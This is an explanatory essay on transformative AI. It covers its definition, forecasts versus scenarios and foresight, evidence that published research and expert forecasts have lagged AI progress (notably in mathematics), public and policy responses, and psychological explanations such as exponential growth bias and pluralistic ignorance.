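# Anticipating transformative AI: concepts, forecasts and scenarios

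## What is transformative AI, and what does it mean to anticipate it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that sets off a change in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Anticipating transformative AI means reasoning about it and preparing for it before it exists.

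Comparing transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions sets a very high bar. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled civilizations. The industrial revolution brought factories, unprecedented population growth and a rising quality of life. Electricity and the internal combustion engine also changed a great deal, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that neither caused change on that scale by itself. Many readers still take the comparison to mean something smaller, which Open Philanthropy, in a later note on the definition, attributed partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution." The organization charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger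 than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Karnofsky knew that his comparison left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed test. AI passes if it can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition. It also passes if it can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. And it passes if some technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advances far enough to drive the transition itself. He thought AI that passed this test would quite likely, though not certainly, meet the short definition as well.

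Neither version requires a machine to resemble a human mind. Karnofsky wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and debates about machine consciousness or emotions don't answer that. He also wanted to include AI with a narrow set of skills. A system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Terms that require general human ability, such as artificial general intelligence, would exclude that system. The broad definition also mattered for his estimate of timing, because transformative AI could arrive in more ways if more kinds of AI count.

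Defining transformative AI by its effects makes the definition hard to apply. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that nobody has said what "comparable to the industrial revolution" means, and people still disagree about where the threshold lies. A transition may also be well under way before most of its effects appear. Open Philanthropy suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been nearly guaranteed, although most of it had yet to occur.

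### From capability to effect

That delay makes it useful to distinguish a few terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the label passes to new models as companies release them. A *capability* is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anybody uses it for that. Researchers often test capabilities with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability into actual use across the economy and society.

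Each step from a benchmark score to a real-world effect can fail or take years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, notes that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. The report also describes how much adoption times vary. Coding assistants reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that diagnoses as well as people do in research settings often takes another three to five years to come into use, because regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to fit it into their work and doctors have to learn to use it.

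For this reason Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages that may happen at different times. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Karnofsky's test mixes these stages. His short definition concerns what has happened to the world, but his condition about jobs concerns what AI *can* do, so in principle AI could meet that condition before many employers had changed anything.

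As of December 2026, AI capabilities have advanced a great deal, but the transition has not happened. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by February 2026. AI performance is less consistent on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. The AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Much less change is visible in the economy.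 In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large."

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was much more confident that careful study would put it at 1% or more, and he called very high uncertainty the only defensible position. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel how AI's impact would rank by 2040 among past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would go beyond agriculture, to a level the scale compares to the rise of humans. Only the last two outcomes come near Karnofsky's threshold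 for transformative AI, and their combined probability is 35%.

### Why try in advance

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of the problems with both waiting to control a technology and acting early. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

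*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the automobile. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in gasoline or how cars would change social life. Today these effects are well known, and they are hard to change because other technologies have developed around the car and depend on it.

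AI seems to fit the pattern. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, argues that the social risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until companies have deployed them at scale, after which regulation is difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The pace of AI development makes both mistakes easier to make. Sarma and colleagues count four major model releases from four companies within 25 days in late 2025. They add that Bengio's review, meant to be annual, needed two interim updates that year because capabilities had advanced.

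*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions two obvious ways out. Regulators can keep their rules flexible and adapt them as they learn, or people can try to work out early which futures a technology might bring.

Collingridge had no faith in early prediction. He thought people make decisions about a new technology in ignorance, because they cannot list everything that might happen, let alone say how likely each outcome is. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling think people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, and they draw attention to his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open so that society never relies on just one.

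Croy makes the good objection that Collingridge's advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge thought impossible. Flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to buy. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody knew there would be any. A planner who knows nothing about the future has no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could say much more about the consequences of electric cars than people in 1908 could say about cars.

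AI in 2026 probably lies between those two cases. Researchers have years of measurements of what models can do, and several trends have been fairly regular. Yet Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably predict when a specific capability will emerge, and benchmark scores are an even weaker guide to effects in the world. Anticipation is therefore worth trying, but it requires more than one method.

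### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

People often confuse the different kinds of methods for anticipating transformative AI. One possible event will show how they differ: by 2030, an AI model succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

A *forecast* is an estimate of how likely the event is, or when it will happen. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for such a forecast. The median expert gave even odds that the event would happen by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, gave even odds by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

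Forecasts have the advantage that events can show them to be wrong. The same panel also estimated the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR, the organization that runs the measurements, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year left. Models now often finish jobs of a day or more, so 2030 also looks late for the eight-hour mark, although "often" is a looser standard than an 80% success rate.

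A *scenario* is a coherent story about one way things could go. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* includes one, "progress continues," in which AI far exceeds what the event requires. By 2030, AI systems can complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, with people supplying only the general direction. This happens because training runs keep growing, data and computing power do not run short, and developers find ways for models to learn on the job. The OECD considers this scenario plausible, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. The scenario lets readers examine each step in a chain of causes and see what else would be true in such a world.

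*Foresight* is the wider practice of exploring several futures to plan for them. Its tools include scenarios and horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities, according to *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* from the UK's Government Office for Science. The office's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) says that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the whole system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Foresight, by contrast, allows for changes in the system itself.

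The OECD's full set of four scenarios shows how this works. In one of the other three, progress stalls, and AI does hours of work quickly but unreliably. In another, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the last, progress accelerates, and AI matches people at cognitive work in general. Suppose a government plans to spend five years retraining office workers as programmers. If progress stalls or slows, the graduates will probably find jobs, many of them checking what AI has written. If progress continues, teaching them to write routine code is a waste, but teaching them to specify and judge large projects may still be useful. If progress accelerates, the plan fails in any form. Without assigning probabilities to the scenarios, the government has learned that it should change the syllabus and, in line with Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible, avoid a five-year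 contract that it cannot leave.

The UK government has its own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it describes as a tool for stress-testing policy and "not predictions." In practice the families overlap. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use forecasts this way too, as defense planners do when they prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. They observe that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. This is fair, but the probability is still useful. The government with the retraining plan has to decide how much to spend guarding against each of the four futures, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of which ones are likely.

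## Does discussion of AI run behind what AI can do?

To judge which futures are likely, people need an accurate idea of what AI can do now. Those who follow AI closely often complain that everyone else's idea is out of date. This complaint combines several claims: that researchers publish findings about old models, that experts underestimate future progress, that the public expects even less progress than experts do, and that legislatures take up advanced AI too late. Each claim needs separate evidence, and the evidence is far better for some than for others.

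### Published research

The best measurements concern academic papers. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculated how far the language models tested in papers were behind the best ones available. Language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. A language model sorted the papers and extracted the details, and two people checked a sample of its work.

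Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The difference between two scores shows how far apart two models are, but a single score means nothing by itself. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best model on the market at the time of the test. Suppose a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 142.0, when the best model on the market was Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. The gap would be 7.9 points.

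Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The median was highest in education, at 12.63 points, and lowest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09. About one paper in six had no gap. The gap also grows by about 4 points a year, because researchers switch to newer models more slowly than companies improve them. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common choice was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

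A reader who sees only a paper's abstract will often miss that the findings come from particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by 23% with each year of publication. Settings also matter, since many recent models can reason at length before they answer. Researchers stated in only 2.2% of the relevant abstracts whether they had turned this on.

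Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites the example of an Oxford study, which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time the press covered it, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2. Still, the errors came mostly from the way users asked their questions, and it isn't obvious that a newer model would fix that.

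The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyze, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if they assume a full year, and rises to 14.84 if they assume no delay. In the 746 papers that state a date and whose model has a score, the median is 3.52 points. Those papers don't require a guess about the date, but they may not be typical. Medical researchers state the date far more often than coding researchers do, and people careful enough to report it may also choose better models. The gap remained positive and kept growing under every delay Gringras and Salahshoor tried, and on two other scales of capability.

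The higher figure of 14.84 assumes no delay, so in effect it compares most papers with the best model on the day of publication. This is closer to what matters to a doctor or official who reads the paper when it comes out.

None of this shows that the findings are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, and they did not rerun any of the experiments on newer models. They did test whether papers with negative conclusions about AI rely on especially weak models, and found no evidence that they do. The difference between negative and positive papers was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An old model is therefore a reason to check whether a result still holds, whether the result is positive or negative about AI.

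### Expert expectation: the case of mathematics

Experts may know the newest models well and still expect too little of the next ones. Mathematics is a good field for checking this, because people can usually agree on whether a problem has been open for a long time and whether a proof works. The best-known open problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI made any serious attempt.

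*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, presents a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median in the previous round, in 2023, was similar, at 27 years, or about 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the task in that round as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents estimated when this would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build AI to do it within a year if it chose to. This should give earlier dates than estimates of when AI will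 actually solve such a problem, since a lab could be able to solve one well before it did so.

AI then improved very quickly at mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) dates AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, to July 2025. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these were minor, and one had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" and that no earlier AI proof had come close.

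On September 8 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid motion. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents. In October the company released more than 700 solutions to other open problems, according to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is also a Millennium problem. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

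The researchers had expected this to take about thirty years, but it took less than two. One early success cannot refute a median forecast, since half of the probability lies before the median date. But an error of about 28 years is large, and other forecasts about mathematics were also too late. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but the unit distance result came less than three years later.

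Forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, were too low as well. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which scores had passed the median forecast for the end of 2025, among people who answered before OpenAI's o3 came out, by the end of 2024. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

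The AI Impacts survey's figure of 2054 for solving a Millennium problem is harder to interpret because it seems inconsistent with another of the survey's forecasts. The same researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Perhaps respondents thought a Millennium problem was beyond human workers too, and so did not count it among those tasks. Or perhaps they gave little thought to their forecasts for individual tasks, including the 2054 figure. The survey also probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

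The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. This condition is easier to meet, and the Riemann proof meets it even if one gives Alpöge much of the credit. The panel disagreed widely, with the top quarter of experts putting the chance at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The median forecast was reasonable, though hardly anyone seems to have expected the event within a year or so. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

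Not all mathematicians expected the Navier-Stokes announcement either. A reporter spoke to more than 20 of them at a congress in July 2026, less than seven weeks before the announcement, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic and seemed to expect AI to go on complementing their work. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, said AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do.

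Even so, people who concluded in the fall of 2026 that AI had finished mathematics were also wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports on a separate set of 49 open problems, of which AI had solved five alone and five with human help. Choosing the problems beforehand gives a better idea of the success rate than a list of successes does, although both counts predate the Riemann proof.

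Mathematics is probably an extreme case, but not the only one. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. He also compared forecasts of company revenue and of AI use at work, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

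Other reviews found more mixed results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined forecast from a set of predictions for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Those forecasters expected unusually fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Although expert expectations lag behind AI progress on many specific questions, it doesn't follow that the people who expect the most progress are the best forecasters.

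### When expectations ran ahead

Experts have also overestimated AI progress, and for much longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, but by a stricter standard of importance the prediction about a theorem wasn't met until 2026. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty-one years later, the best AI agents still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

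The disappointments started almost at once. In 1966 a committee advising the US government judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding fell. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had yet produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and support shrank there too. Programs that handled small puzzles had failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Another boom in the 1980s, centred on programs that applied rules collected from specialists, also ended in disappointment.

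Simon's error shows that people don't always underestimate AI progress. A survey of AI pioneers in 1965 would have shown expectations decades ahead of what AI could do. The implications for today's forecasts are less clear, because Simon was extrapolating from a few programs to all human work, whereas the people who underestimated progress on FrontierMath had a specific test and recent scores to go on. Both cases show that expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee good judgment about how soon it will improve.

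Current critics argue that much talk about AI is again running ahead of what it can do. Morris (2026), in *VET*, thinks American media both exaggerate AI and play it down, and she divides the common positions into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. She cites self-driving cars as evidence against hype. They work and have a better safety record than human drivers, but public distrust, regulation and infrastructure have made them spread far more slowly than predicted. This is a good objection to predictions about how fast a technology will spread, but it doesn't show that people overrate what the cars can do. Morris herself lists misunderstandings about their safety among the reasons for the slow spread.

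The critics have a stronger case against the recent alarm about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. On November 5, 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the evaluator METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one skeptic complained that the report "is missing too much." Even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, said that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The talk does run ahead of what outsiders can check, and without the data they can't tell whether it also runs ahead of what AI can do.

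Researchers disagree about what AI can already do. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 of them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, states that 22.3% said it already exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but with views this far apart, whether discussion runs behind or ahead of what AI can do depends heavily on whose account of current AI one starts from.

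### Public opinion

The public generally expects less AI progress than experts do. On the 2025 expert panel's questions, members of the public predicted slower progress in 71% of cases, according to Portfolio. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Experts have underestimated several kinds of progress, so the gap between public expectations and actual progress may be larger than the gap between public and expert expectations.

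The gap between the public and experts varies by question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. But its median forecast for the longest task AI would manage by the end of 2026 was 3 hours, only slightly below the experts' figure.

In another 2026 study, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues asked 401 members of the public, along with economists, AI specialists and superforecasters, which of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 was most likely. Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the public and the AI specialists leaned somewhat more toward rapid progress than the superforecasters did. All the groups gave broadly similar answers, so there was little lag between the public and the professionals on this question.

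The most widely quoted comparisons of experts and the public measure whether people think AI will be good, not how capable they expect it to be. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. On jobs the split was 73% to 23%, as PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. PC Gamer points out that Pew carried out the survey in 2024 and counted people as experts if they worked on AI and had presented or published at an AI conference. More importantly, pessimism about AI's effects doesn't imply low expectations of its capability. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work within five years expects much faster progress than most experts do, but may be very pessimistic about jobs.

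Everyday experience may still leave many people with a dated impression of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, with an Anthropic employee who works on it all day. The labs also see new models weeks before anybody else. The contrast is plausible, but the manager is imagined. Measuring this lag properly would require asking a representative sample what current AI can do and checking the answers against tests. The surveys above mostly cover people's views of the future or their feelings.

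### Policy

There is no comparable measurement for policy, but some dates are useful. Grace and colleagues describe 2023 as the year when governments in the US, the UK and the EU began to address AI regulation, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, but the European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021. That proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules before the act passed, and they took effect in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. By then companies were selling models that reasoned at length and worked as agents.

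In the United States, attention to the most extreme risks came later and suddenly. Until September 2026, according to Axios, the political backlash centered mainly on tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." By the next afternoon, members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Senator Ted Cruz, who had been one of the loudest advocates of winning the AI race against China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Some members had acted earlier, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

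Legislation still lagged behind concern about AI at the end of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had passed. Mother Jones reports that state laws and agreements with the White House are slowly establishing requirements for independent audits, but that for now evaluators such as METR need the companies' permission to get in.

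These dates show that passing a law takes longer than releasing a new model. Whether that difference counts as a lag depends on when a legislature should have acted, and people who disagree about the risks will disagree about that. Collingridge's dilemma makes the question harder, since a law passed in 2021 might have entrenched rules for the wrong kind of system. The claim that policy runs behind AI is plausible, and the European case supports it, but the examples given so far do not establish it.

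Researchers have, by contrast, measured the lag in published research, though its size is uncertain. The lag in expert expectations has also been measured, because forecasters recorded numerical predictions and AI then progressed faster than they predicted, most dramatically in mathematics. For the public, researchers have measured differences from experts on many questions, but not how far people's beliefs are from what AI can do today. The rival claim, that talk runs ahead of capability, was plainly true of Simon in 1965. Nobody has tested whether it describes discussion in 2026 in general with anything like the care of the *Frontier Lag* audit.

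## Why does discussion fall behind?

Writers on AI have proposed at least six reasons why people are slow to recognize what it can do. Two of them rely on psychological tendencies that experiments support. People underestimate growth that keeps doubling, and they hesitate to react to a possible danger when others seem calm. Nobody knows how much either tendency contributes to the lag in discussion of AI. The evidence for the other four reasons is mostly historical or circumstantial, and some of them imply that being slow is reasonable.

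### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) gives the example of a disease that starts with one case and doubles each day. On day 27, about 67 million people have it, less than 1% of a world population of 7.5 billion. By day 34, everyone has it. The disease looks like a minor problem for almost four weeks, and a straight-line projection from its recent daily increase would underestimate the number of cases on day 34 by billions.

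*Intuition and exponential growth* defines *exponential growth bias* as the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth. It's an easy mistake to make. In another of Meikle's examples, people choose between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. A University of Kansas article on his research, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, gives the penny's final value as more than $184 billion. The correct value is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

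To measure the bias, Meikle gave each of 455 Americans one of six interest rates and asked them to guess, without a calculator, how much $1 would grow to in a bank account. At 10% a year the dollar becomes $6.73 after 20 years, and 61% of people guessed too low. At 100% a year it becomes about $1.05 million, and 92% guessed too low. The median error at that rate was $1.03 million, so at least half of that group did little better than if they had guessed zero.

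A reviewer who re-examined a seminal study of this bias, which researchers still cite heavily, found serious flaws in it and took them as a reminder that experienced scientists underestimate exponential growth too. But there is other evidence for the bias. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment with 122 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had heard a great deal about exponential growth. The participants still underestimated it badly, especially on ordinary charts of an epidemic at a later stage. They came close to the right answer on some charts with a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

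It is much less clear that the bias explains what people think about AI. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or whether they already could. He counted four of the tasks as already done. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although an AI had beaten four professionals earlier that year, and 7% of people answered "never." The median answer for identifying types of cancer, which he dated to 2016, was 2030. These people seem to have been out of date, but Meikle did not test whether the bias contributed. They may have missed the news about poker. The cancer example is also debatable, because the television report he cites described IBM's Watson matching doctors' choices of treatment, which is a different task.

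Meikle also expected the public to predict slower progress than experts do, but he found the reverse. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions. The public's median date for a 50% chance of AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with 2045 in an earlier survey of experts. For a computer that could pass for human through an hour of typed conversation, the public's median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The experts had answered years before, in one case in 2009, so the public had seen more progress. Even so, if the bias made people expect far too little of AI, the public should have given later dates than the experts, unless the experts were equally biased.

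His remaining experiments concern another bias, *motivated reasoning*, which leads people toward conclusions they would like to be true. In one, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their answers implied about the comparison in 50 years. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improved by 50% a year, learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants compared computers with chimpanzees. People agreed with the implication slightly less when it concerned humans (4.29 on a seven-point scale) than when it concerned chimpanzees (4.54). The gap was more than half a point among those who had chosen the faster growth rates. People may reject what their own answers imply when they dislike the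 result, but they may also have found it more plausible that computers would surpass chimpanzees.

In another experiment, 639 people rated four statements about technological progress, including one that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Average agreement across the four was about half a point lower when the statements came with bad consequences, such as mass unemployment. Adding a pleasant consequence made no difference. Some participants may have believed the claim about computers but doubted the one about jobs. A further experiment, with 909 people, found no significant evidence that unwelcome consequences made exponential growth bias worse. Meikle and Bonner later published two experiments on the same themes in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people resist bad news about AI, but weaker evidence that they misjudge AI because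 they misjudge exponential growth.

Some people who doubt a trend have studied it closely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that the length of the tasks AI can complete, which had been doubling every five to seven months, was about to level off. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. The essay calls this "exponential blindness," but the researchers had examined the trend, and it is reasonable to ask whether an exponential trend will continue.

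People who expect exponential growth can also plan around it. Meikle mentions the biochemists who set out in 1990 to transcribe the human genome in 15 years, though they had transcribed only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. They counted on faster computers and finished in 13 years. If the bias is a major cause of the lag, showing people AI trends on a logarithmic chart should change their expectations a lot. An experiment could easily test this, and a small effect would count against the theory.

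### Waiting for others to react

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then let white smoke in through a vent. According to CNM's social psychology textbook, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes, but when students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, even after smoke had filled the room. If each group member had been as likely to act as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

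The usual explanation is *pluralistic ignorance*. Nobody is sure whether the smoke is dangerous, so everyone checks how the others are reacting. The others look calm because they are checking too, and each person concludes that nothing is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He thinks the people in the smoky room are mainly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There will be plenty of signs that AGI is close, but people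 will always be able to dispute what they mean, so anyone who waits for general agreement that it's time to act will act too late.

Yudkowsky's case is partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that if the people closest to a breakthrough can't see it coming, any sign is unlikely to convince everyone else. But he chose these examples knowing how they ended, and the genome project shows that people sometimes do see a breakthrough coming.

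Katja Grace (2021) doubts that even real fire alarms work the way he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks people rarely need a single event to make fear respectable. Instead, evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process may not be good enough for AI.

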